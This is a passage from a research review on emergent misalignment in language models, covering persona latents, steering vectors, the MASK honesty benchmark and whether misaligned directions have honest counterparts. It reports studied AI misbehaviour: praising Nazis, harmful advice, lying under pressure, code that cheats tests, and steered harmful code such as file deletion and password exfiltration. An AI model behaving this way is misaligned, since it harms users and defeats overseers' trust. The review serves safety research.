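# Do misaligned-persona directions in language models have honest counterparts?

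## What does it mean for misalignment to lie along a direction?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code then gives malicious or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Several research groups report that a few patterns in the model's internal activity account for much of this change, and that they can strengthen or weaken the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. Mathematically, each pattern is a direction, so it has a reverse. If pushing a model one way makes it malicious, pushing it the other way might make it honest, or honesty might be something separate that researchers have to look for elsewhere.

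Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has not been fine-tuned, completes the sentence and then continues into scraps of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, gives a two-sentence answer and stops. A developer who fine-tunes a model on one narrow task normally expects its behavior to change on that task and stay much the same on everything else.

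### The insecure-code experiment

Results from Jan Betley and colleagues contradicted that expectation in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant replies with insecure code. The assistant doesn't mention the security flaw, which the user didn't ask for. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared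 with about 6% on a wider set, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the questions.

Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One pairs the same user requests with secure code. The other, called educational-insecure, keeps the insecure replies word for word but changes the requests so that the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned. Since the code in educational-insecure was identical to the original insecure code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the misalignment depends on what the examples imply about the assistant, because giving a user vulnerable code suggests bad intent unless the user asked for it for a legitimate reason.

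Later work found that the educational framing does not make the insecure examples harmless in every model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When they wrapped those questions in classroom wording like that of the training data, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the wrapping. The results for ordinary questions remain consistent with the idea about implied intent.

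*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), offers one explanation of why fine-tuning a model on bad code can lead it to praise Nazis. The model's original training text is full of characters, some of them nasty, and the model learns to simulate many of these characters, or personas. On this account, fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens a misaligned persona, because such a persona makes the bad training answers more likely. The misbehaviour spreads because the persona comes with a whole range of other behaviour. This explanation is not settled. Domingues and colleagues list rivals, some based on the intent or context that the data implies and others on properties of the training process. They point out that the explanations are hard to test against one another because each rests on a different mix of data, models and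 training set-ups.

The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then scored the change from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible outcome). Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, Gemma-4-31B 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001. Qwen's score may be so low because their fine-tuning method reaches only part of its unusual architecture. Most of the evidence below comes from GPT-4o and from small and mid-sized open models, and it may not carry over unchanged to others.

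### Activations, directions and how to change them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it keeps a running list of numbers, usually several thousand of them, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it, so the stream is a sum. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts 2*l* + 1 contributions at the input of layer *l*, one from the token's initial encoding and two from every earlier layer (numbered from zero), which makes 41 at layer 20. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can also add numbers of their own to it between layers.

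We can treat the list of numbers at a given layer as an arrow, *h*, in a space with several thousand dimensions. A direction is an arrow *v* of length one in the same space. The dot product *h · v*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, measures how far *h* extends along *v*. Misalignment lies along *v* if *h · v* is higher when the model gives misaligned answers than when it does not, and if changing *h · v* changes how the model behaves. A direction might meet the first condition but not the second, in which case it would indicate misalignment but be of no use for controlling it.

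Cosine similarity measures whether two directions agree:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u · v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In spaces this large, two arrows picked at random are almost always close to right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically around 0.016 in size. A cosine of 0.3 between two directions from different experiments is therefore far too large to be chance, but the directions are still far from identical.

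The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. A researcher collects two sets of responses that differ in the trait of interest, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts:

*r* = mean of *h* over *D*⁺ − mean of *h* over *D*⁻

Dividing *r* by its length gives the unit vector *v*. In work on refusal, *D*⁺ holds harmful requests and *D*⁻ harmless ones. In work on emergent misalignment, *D*⁺ holds misaligned answers and *D*⁻ aligned ones. The subtraction captures every average difference between the sets. If the misaligned answers are also shorter or ruder, *v* will partly reflect length or rudeness, and calling it a "misalignment direction" overstates what the method has established.

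With a direction in hand, researchers can intervene in two ways, which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for refusal and which work identically for misalignment. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

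*h′* = *h* − (*h · v*)*v*

This form assumes that *v* has length one. For a vector *r* of any other length, the term to subtract is (*h · r* / ‖*r*‖²)*r*.

Suppose *h* = (2, 5) and *v* = (1, 0), so that *h · v* = 2. Ablation sets this component to zero, giving (0, 5). Steering with α = −2 gives the same result, but α = −6 gives (−4, 5). Only steering strong enough to make the component negative, as in the second case, tests what lies opposite the misaligned direction. A successful ablation shows that the model misbehaves less without the component, but not how it behaves when the component is negative. Zero is also not necessarily the component's normal value in a healthy model.

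Strong steering sometimes makes a model's answers incoherent or causes them to break off abruptly, because a vector added at every token shifts the model's whole state whether or not the shift suits the sentence being written. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain-language companion to the persona paper, calls the technique a "blunt instrument" for this reason. Wang and colleagues therefore used the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

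Studies in this area also often use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few components drawn from a very large stock. Each component, called a latent, has its own direction. The autoencoder that OpenAI trained on GPT-4o's activations had 2.1 million latents, including one the team named the "toxic persona" latent. Researchers don't need contrasting sets of answers to train a sparse autoencoder, but they do need a way to pick out the latents that matter.

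A rank-one adapter is a very small form of fine-tuning. Training keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two vectors, *b* and *a*, so the adapter contributes *b*(*a · x*) for any input *x*. The size of this contribution varies with the input, but it always lies along *b*. If such a small adapter can misalign a model, *b* is an obvious place to look for a misalignment direction.

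### How researchers score misalignment

Most papers report a misalignment rate, and most of them follow the convention of the original experiment. Dubiński and colleagues describe it in full. They put eight open-ended questions to the model and collect 100 answers to each. One question asks for a way to make a quick buck, another offers the model a single wish, and another asks what it really thinks about women and men. A judge model, GPT-4o, then gives every answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well the answer fits human values and one for coherence. Refusals drop out, as do answers that consist of stray code and answers with a coherence score of 50 or less. Of those left, any with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned:

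misalignment rate = misaligned coherent answers / all coherent answers

Fine-tuning and steering both damage a model's prose, so the coherence floor keeps garbled answers from being counted as malicious. Under the judge's instructions, an answer can be completely wrong and still score 100 for coherence. But because the floor excludes incoherent answers, a low misalignment rate after steering means little without the share of answers that were coherent. If strong steering turns 90 of 100 answers into nonsense and the other ten are harmless, the misalignment rate is 0% even though the model is useless.

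Rates from different papers are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and graded answers from 1 to 5 on a stricter rubric, counting only 4 and 5 as misaligned. Their rubric does not count a wish for power if the question invited it, unless the model proposes harmful means or ends. They also sampled a new answer whenever the first was incoherent, off-topic, absurd or a refusal. A rate of 20% under their rubric is a stronger finding than 20% under the usual one.

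The misalignment rate tracks deception poorly. Domingues and colleagues compared the rate with separate measures of eight kinds of misbehaviour, across 104 combinations of model and dataset. It correlated well with the overall size of the change (0.84), but the rate on the eight standard questions accounted for only 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for hostility to humans. After training on one dataset of bad mathematics answers, the rate was zero, but deception had risen by 31% of the maximum possible increase. Each combination had only one training run, so the individual figures are rough, but the general pattern means that a fall in the misalignment rate is weak evidence that a model has become more honest.

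### Honesty, accuracy and the MASK benchmark

A model is honest when it says what it believes, and accurate when what it says is true. The official US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked directly, but writes that the rate was below 5% when drafting a press release for a client who would like better news. Its direct answer is accurate, but its press release is dishonest. A second model believes the rate was 14% and writes 14% in the press release, whatever the client would prefer. That model is honest but inaccurate. A test that only checks the press releases against the facts would mark both models wrong without showing which one was dishonest.

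*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether what a model says under pressure matches what it believes. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The benchmark has 1,500 human-written examples, 1,000 of them public, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as the poverty rate. The model first receives a pressure prompt, a situation that gives it a reason to state something false. It then receives neutral questions about the same proposition, asked three times, plus two indirect yes-or-no questions. If the neutral answers agree with each other, the benchmark counts them as the model's belief. This definition avoids the debate over whether a model really believes anything.

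A judge model extracts the value each reply gives for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the statement under pressure differs from the belief, the model being tested has lied. Accuracy is measured separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. On 150 examples, the automatic pipeline agreed with the team's hand labels 86.4% of the time.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six forms this pressure takes. Some prompts make it convenient to deny a well-known fact, and others give the model private facts and encourage it to tell the user a different story. The rest test whether the model sticks to an earlier falsehood, makes up statistics, continues a draft that already contains falsehoods, or writes disinformation on request.

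The MASK honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples on which the model does not lie. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of examples, so it scored 55.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60), so a more accurate model is not necessarily more honest. These models were available in early 2025, and the results are only weak evidence about current ones.

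MASK's honesty score is the percentage of examples on which a model does not lie, so evasion and the lack of a consistent belief both count in the model's favour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples, for a score of 73.4%, yet Ren and colleagues found no model that openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. At least 27 points of Claude's score must therefore come from evasion, refusal or the lack of a settled belief. This matters when using the score to judge an intervention, because one that simply made a model vaguer would raise the score. MASK also covers only outright false statements, so it does not detect a model that misleads by leaving things out.

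### Three claims about an honest counterpart

From here on, an honest counterpart means a direction that makes a model honest as broadly as the misaligned direction makes it misbehave. People often group three different claims under this idea, and each needs its own evidence.

The boldest claim is that the reverse of the misaligned direction is an honesty direction. If *v* is the misaligned direction, steering along −*v*, past the point where ablation would stop, should make a model more willing to state what it believes when lying would be convenient. A lower misalignment rate would not establish this, because a model can stop recommending bank robbery and still put a false poverty rate in a press release.

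A more modest claim is that a separate honest direction exists. Researchers would look for it by contrasting honest with dishonest answers, without reference to emergent misalignment, and it could lie at almost any angle to *v*. If its cosine with *v* were close to −1, it would be nearly the same as *v* reversed. If the cosine were near zero, honesty and emergent misalignment would be largely separate inside the model, and suppressing emergent misalignment would give little reason to expect honesty.

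The remaining claim is that when steering or training moves a model along either direction, the resulting honesty holds in new settings. Those settings include questions unlike the ones used to find the direction, kinds of pressure that MASK does not contain, and prompts that resemble the original bad training data. For example, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational dataset looked almost perfectly aligned until the questions resembled the classroom setting of its training data.

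## How were the misaligned directions found?

OpenAI searched for a misaligned direction by comparing GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. Other groups used rank-one adapters, or took the difference between mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues started from the name of a trait, such as "evil", and instructed a model to act it out. Each group then tested its direction by steering a model with it.

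### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Insecure code and praise for Nazis have no obvious connection, so Wang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the model. They wanted several misaligned models because a change found in only one might be specific to its dataset. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. They then used nine misaligned models in the search, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code.

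The team trained its sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any chat training. The training data were middle-layer activations on 136 billion tokens of text. The autoencoder rebuilds each activation from just 64 of its 2.1 million latents. Wang and colleagues chose the base model because they expected the concepts behind the misbehaviour to form during pre-training, the first stage of training. They kept the autoencoder fixed and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each latent *i* they computed

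Δ*ᵢ* = mean of *zᵢ* in the fine-tuned model − mean of *zᵢ* in the original model

where *zᵢ* is the latent's activity on one token. The averages cover the team's 44 misalignment questions. The team ranked all the latents by their rise, averaged over the nine models, and numbered each one by its rank. Latent #10 is therefore the one with the tenth-largest rise.

Fine-tuning changes many things at once, so a large rise in a latent does not show that it causes misalignment. To test this, the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths, from 0.05 to 0.75. The final set was the ten latents that misaligned GPT-4o most while keeping incoherent answers within the team's 10% cap. Steering with the same latents at negative strengths made the misaligned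 models less misaligned.

The table lists the ten latents, and its right-hand column gives each one's rank when the team measured the rise on the training examples, without using the 44 questions.

| Latent | Text that activates it most | Rank on training examples |
|---|---|---|
| #10, toxic persona | Toxic speech, quotes from morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #89, sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes | 73 |
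| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | 45 |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter | 47 |
| #340, "what not to do" | Sarcastic accounts of the opposite of common sense | 795 |
| #274, conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises | Below 1,000 |
| #401, miscellaneous fiction | Narrative text of mixed genres | 573 |
| #249, understatement | Fiction that plays down serious events | 322 |
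| #269, scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and experiences | 316 |
| #573, first-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue | Below 1,000 |

The toxic persona latent had the strongest effect. With it turned up, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character, and when offered a wish it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. The name "persona" implies that the latent represents a character rather than simply responding to nasty words. Wang and colleagues checked this with 15,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and 15,000 ordinary prompts. Some jailbreaks tell the model to become a character without rules, while others disguise the request, for example as historical research. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the latent's peak activity scored 0.96 at separating the character jailbreaks from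 ordinary prompts and 0.93 at separating them from the other jailbreaks. The second score is better evidence that the latent tracks a character, because most jailbreaks of either kind aim at forbidden content.

More independent support comes from the reasoning models that OpenAI trained by rewarding bad answers. Some of these models wrote about taking on a "bad boy" persona, or personas from well-known jailbreaks, in the reasoning they produced before answering.

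The sarcasm latents are more surprising, but they fit the training data. Someone who writes a long passage of terrible advice is often joking, so a model that has learned to imitate sarcastic writers can already produce such passages. The sarcasm latents' directions are more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they aren't identical, and some of these latents also cause factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in the latent for sarcasm in fiction and gave more absurd answers, whereas training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate the understatement latent. Wang and colleagues compared the rates of absurd answers using only one model per dataset, and they say their understanding of how latents combine is limited.

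Wang and colleagues also tested the idea that fine-tuning strengthens the toxic persona because the persona makes bad training answers more likely. They steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured the probability it assigned to each dataset's answers. The wrong answers became more probable in every advice dataset, and the correct answers became less probable in almost all of them. A model can therefore fit bad advice better just by moving in this direction, before it learns anything about medicine or cars, but the experiment does not show how training moves it there.

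The latent also becomes more active before the misbehaviour is visible. The team trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona latent was already substantially more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. Part of this lead probably arises because a latent's average activity can rise by any small amount, while the score only counts answers bad enough to cross a threshold. A developer could still use the latent as an early warning. Latent #10 separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison, although it can miss other problems. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, some models gave garbled and occasionally malicious replies, yet the latent was not very active.

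The search covered only latents whose activations rise. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later examined the 1,000 latents whose activations fall the most and found that turning some of them back up re-aligns a misaligned model.

### Making the fine-tuning as small as possible

In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that still misaligns a model. They reproduced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters, and with a single rank-one adapter on one weight matrix. In their summary of this work, Wang and colleagues add that models of 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent. High coherence makes the result easier to interpret because fewer of the bad answers can be by-products of a damaged model.

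A rank-one adapter can write along only one vector, so the result shows that adding varying amounts of that vector at a single point is enough to misalign a model. The comparison on GPT-4o cannot show this, because fine-tuning there could have changed much besides the ten latents. However, a rank-one adapter can learn only a one-directional solution, and a model fine-tuned without this restriction may become misaligned in some other way.

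Anna Soligo and colleagues used similar small models to extract a difference-in-means direction, subtracting a misaligned model's average activations on its aligned answers from those on its misaligned answers. Both sets of answers come from the same fine-tuned model, so anything that fine-tuning changed equally in all answers cancels out. Adding the resulting vector to the original chat model made it misaligned. Ablating the vector made many misaligned models more aligned, including ones it did not come from. The same subtraction also gave separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. In models with several rank-one adapters, some adapters appeared to specialise in this way, so even a very small fine-tune may contain several directions.

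Misaligned directions can also be found without any fine-tuning. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Jacob Dunefsky (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct one request for a Python web server and the beginning of an answer. He then used gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network's weights, to find a vector that would make the model continue with a chosen piece of harmful code. He did this for four pieces of code. One deletes all the server's files, one sends out its password file, and the other two let an outsider run commands on the server.

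All four vectors made the model more likely to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Dunefsky asked the model which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and with one vector, 17 of 100 answers mentioned Hitler, compared with none from the unsteered model. The vectors often caused refusals, so he added another vector that suppresses refusal. Used alone, that vector caused much less misalignment, though it produced some of the stereotyped language in answers about gender roles.

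The four vectors were not very similar, though their cosines with one another, which ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, were well above chance. Dunefsky made another vector by training the model to say that killing all humans would be a fun way to pass the time, and its cosines with the code vectors were at most 0.115. Many directions can evidently misalign the same model, so a successful steering experiment does not prove that a researcher has found the only misaligned direction, or the one that fine-tuning uses. Increasing the strength of one vector also changed the topic of the model's output from surveillance and suppressing dissent to code and hacking, which is what Dunefsky had originally optimised the vector to produce.

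### Persona vectors

Finding a persona vector doesn't require a misaligned model. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Lambert describes how it works. The researcher names a trait and briefly describes it. A strong language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to elicit the trait and one to suppress it. System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. The model under study answers questions under both prompts, and the researcher averages its activations over the tokens of each answer. The persona vector is the mean for answers that show the trait minus the mean for answers that don't. This gives one vector per layer, and the researcher keeps the one that steers the model most strongly.

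Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. In Lambert's rough account, steering along the evil vector with a coefficient of 0.5 makes the model's advice slightly less ethical but still mostly helpful. At 1.5 the model recommends manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. As the coefficient rises, sycophancy goes from mild agreeableness to absurd flattery, and hallucination from small inventions to entirely fictional people and scientific findings. Negative coefficients weaken each trait. The coefficients depend on the length of the vector, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's strengths. Some research suggests that the effect shrinks when the coefficient becomes too large.

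The vectors also work as measuring instruments. How far the activation at the last token of a prompt extends along a vector predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait, before the model has written a word of it. Chen and colleagues found a similar relationship in fine-tuning, where models that moved further along a vector during training tended to show more of the trait afterwards. A related measure compares the activations on a training example with the base model's own, and flags examples that are likely to shift the model's character. It can catch some that pass ordinary content filters. (Chen and colleagues also applied the vectors during training, to prevent the shift.)

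One weakness of the method is that a model instructed to be evil is playing a part, so its activations may reflect the odd instruction as well as the evil. If the vector captured only the instruction, there would be little reason to expect fine-tuning on bad data, which involves no such instruction, to move a model along it. The correlation with fine-tuning therefore suggests that acting out a trait and acquiring it through training have at least something in common inside the model. It can't show that the vector is the main cause of the change, because training moves a model along many directions at once.

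### The search in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's search on it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) reports a similar search in four open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field, then ranked latents by the difference between the two copies. This comparison is stricter than OpenAI's because an increase in a latent's activity that comes simply from training on a lot of medical text should appear in both copies and cancel out.

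Most of the 200 latents that rose most seemed unrelated to misalignment and concerned things like conversation structure, but some in every model related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or role-play. The team read automatically generated descriptions of the latents, picked about 30 plausible ones per model and steered aligned copies with each, again allowing at most 10% of answers to be incoherent.

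| Model | Latents tried | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest misalignment rate under steering | Rate after fine-tuning on bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 20.7% |

The 62.1% comes from a latent that activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character. It closely resembles OpenAI's toxic persona, including the cynical villain's voice, although the steered model's responses sometimes included a disclaimer that the suggestions were hypothetical. In the other models, the strongest latents had different themes, including strict views on gender roles in Gemma 2, propaganda-like praise in Llama and Machiavellian strategy in Qwen.

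Steering clearly beat fine-tuning only in Gemma 3. Each rate comes from 240 answers, 30 to each of the eight standard questions, so a rate near 25% has a margin of error of several percentage points. Steering's small lead over fine-tuning in Llama is well within that margin. The steering column also reports the best result from many latents and strengths, which biases its rates upward.

A control experiment suggests that steering with just any latent would not misalign a model. Vetter and colleagues picked 50 latents at random from the same top-200 lists in three of the models. At their best steering strengths, these produced average misalignment rates of 0.06% to 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked latents. The hand-picked averages are still low because about four in five of those latents failed to cause misalignment. The size of a latent's rise did not predict how well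 it steered, so ranking alone would not have identified the latents that cause misalignment.

Steering down worked well in some cases. One Gemma 2 latent, which the team associates with megalomaniacal declarations, brought the misalignment rate close to 1% after fine-tuning in all three fields. In Gemma 3, the best latent for this purpose reduced the rate from 35.0% to 4.2% after medical training, from 25.4% to 8.8% after legal training and from 27.1% to 7.1% after security training. It was a different latent from the one that had caused the most misalignment. The strongest latents for misaligning Gemma 2 and Qwen failed to re-align those models across the three fields. A latent that can make a healthy model misbehave is therefore not necessarily the one responsible for a particular model's misbehaviour. (Turning up latents that had fallen in fine-tuning worked about as well.)

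To see where such latents might come from, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the latents. The top documents often featured fictional villains, domination or mockery. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new questions and answers based on the documents, and training on these raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the starting documents were random. The villainous content appears to matter, but so does presenting it as an assistant's answer, or perhaps in a language model's phrasing.

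The results come from one training run per model and dataset, and from only one or a few layers of each model. The team also chose the latents by reading descriptions, which is subjective and could miss a latent with a dull or misleading label. However, an earlier search with a different selection method had already found three of the four Llama latents and one of the Qwen latents.

### What the methods assume

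Every method here requires the researcher to know already which behaviour to look for. Wang and colleagues had questions that bring out misalignment and a judge model that could recognise it. Soligo and colleagues needed answers already sorted into aligned and misaligned. Dunefsky had to write the harmful code himself, and building a persona vector starts with the name of a trait. Vetter and colleagues had the standard questions and a list of themes to look for in the descriptions.

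Wang and colleagues tested how well their search would work with less of this knowledge. They measured how much each latent's activation rose on 100 examples from each training dataset, without the questions designed to expose misalignment. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million, so someone reading the top 100 might well have noticed them. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000. They still needed their questions and their judge to learn which latents changed behaviour. They also describe emergent misalignment as a fairly easy case, because the misbehaviour is common and easy to grade, and the fine-tuning is short enough that little else changes.

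Each method also depends on an assumption about how misalignment is stored. A fixed autoencoder can only show that existing latents have become stronger or weaker, and would have no latent for a concept that fine-tuning created. An unusually small adapter might not work the same way as ordinary fine-tuning, and a trait acted out on instruction might differ from one acquired in training. Because these assumptions differ, it is reassuring that SAE latents, difference-in-means vectors and rank-one adapters can all misalign a model through a single direction, though not necessarily the same one.

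The choice of behaviour affects what the search finds. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code that cheats to pass automatic tests. The model scored 0% on their misalignment questions, but it was more deceptive in separate evaluations, for instance by confidently answering questions that required tools it didn't have. When the team repeated the search with prompts from those evaluations, it found another latent, which activates on conversations in which one character lies to another. Steering with this latent made GPT-4o claim answers from missing tools more often, while steering with the toxic persona latent did not.

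## Do different misaligned models share one direction?

Models fine-tuned from the same starting model on bad medical, financial or sports advice appear to share much the same misaligned direction. Models fine-tuned on insecure code fit this pattern less well. In one experiment, ablating a code-trained model's direction in an advice-trained model more than tripled the advice-trained model's misalignment rate. If each kind of bad data produces its own direction, researchers looking for an honest counterpart would have several reversed directions to check.

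### Evidence from models trained on bad advice

Soligo and colleagues compared several fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The copies all began as the same model, so their activations use the same coordinates and a cosine between their directions is meaningful. According to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, most of the cosines between directions from different datasets were above 0.8, but they dispute that the result holds generally.

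Ablation gave similar results. Soligo and colleagues took a difference-in-means direction from a medical-advice model trained with only nine rank-one adapters. Ablating it in that model cut the misalignment rate from 11.25% to 1%. Ablating the same direction in a model trained on extreme-sports advice with 336 larger adapters cut the rate from 20.2% to 4.5%. The direction therefore accounts for most of the second model's misbehaviour, despite its different training data and much larger fine-tune.

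However, two directions with a low cosine can still have similar effects. When Soligo and colleagues misaligned the model with a single rank-one adapter, the vector that the adapter wrote had a cosine of only 0.04 with their main direction at the same layer. They then steered the original model with each vector separately, and the resulting changes in later layers had a cosine of 0.42. Later layers are non-linear, so quite different vectors can cause related changes. A low cosine at one layer is therefore weak evidence that two models misbehave for different reasons.

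Different misaligned models may also share the components that produce the direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical, financial and sports advice. They tested 368 attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They copied each head's output from the misaligned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the original's activations toward the misaligned direction. The same three heads ranked in the top five for all three models.

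Haseeb and Tahir then did the reverse, replacing the output of each misaligned model's top five heads with the original model's output. The misalignment rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers gave rates of 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%. These figures come from only nine questions, with 16 answers to each. They also computed all three directions from the same set of answers, written by the medical model, so the models may look more alike than they would if each direction came from its own model's answers.

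### A subspace that exists before fine-tuning

If separately fine-tuned models share a direction, the original model may already contain it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this by extracting the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the model Soligo and colleagues used, before any fine-tuning on bad data.

Ordinary persona vectors come from two sets of answers that differ in wording as well as in character. Nadaf's method removes the difference in wording. He had the model write each answer once, under a neutral prompt. He then fed that answer back to the model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. He checked that the answer's tokens were identical both times, so any difference in the activations on those tokens must come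 from the system prompt's description of the speaker.

He averaged the differences over each answer and kept the four directions that captured most of the variation. Together, these four directions and all their combinations form a subspace. He did this in each of four domains, one of which was code, and measured how far the subspaces overlapped:

overlap = average squared cosine between matching directions of the two subspaces

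The overlap between subspaces from different domains averaged 0.513, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Identical subspaces would have an overlap of 1, and random ones of this size about 0.0008, so the domains' subspaces share a lot but are not the same.

The method could be detecting writing style. Subspaces that Nadaf built from contrasts in style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, presumably because formal and casual writing differ in much the same way whatever the topic. But the part shared by the four persona subspaces overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.182, so style explains a minority of it.

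The most direct evidence about fine-tuned models comes from three that Turner and colleagues had published, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Nadaf measured how training had shifted each model's activations and removed a component common to all three shifts. The remaining shifts scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means complete agreement, while random adapters of matching size scored 0.11 after the same processing. None of the three models was trained on code. The comparison included code only through the original model's response to descriptions of a speaker, so the overlap of 0.513 does not establish that fine-tuning on insecure code shifts a model the same way.

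Steering gave a strong result in one direction and a weaker one in the other. Adding the extracted component to the original model at increasing strengths raised its misalignment rate from zero to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, with at least 98% of answers still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misalignment, and a fine-tuned model scored 27.7% on the same questions. But when Nadaf removed the component from an already fine-tuned model while it was generating answers, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 52%. (Removing it throughout fine-tuning had a much larger effect.)

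A subspace already in the model is therefore enough to cause misalignment, but removing it leaves most of a fine-tuned model's misbehaviour. Soligo and colleagues removed more than three-quarters of the misbehaviour in their test across datasets. They took their direction from a model that was already misaligned, whereas Nadaf took his from system prompts and intervened at only three layers. Either difference could explain why they removed more. Nadaf also tested only one model, which had already been through chat training, so his experiments can't show whether the subspace formed during pre-training.

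### Models trained on code

Li and colleagues extracted difference-in-means directions from models trained on a wider range of data. Besides advice and insecure code, they used a dataset in which the assistant expresses unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote two datasets as code without changing the content. In the code version of the tastes dataset, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns the line about recorder solos.

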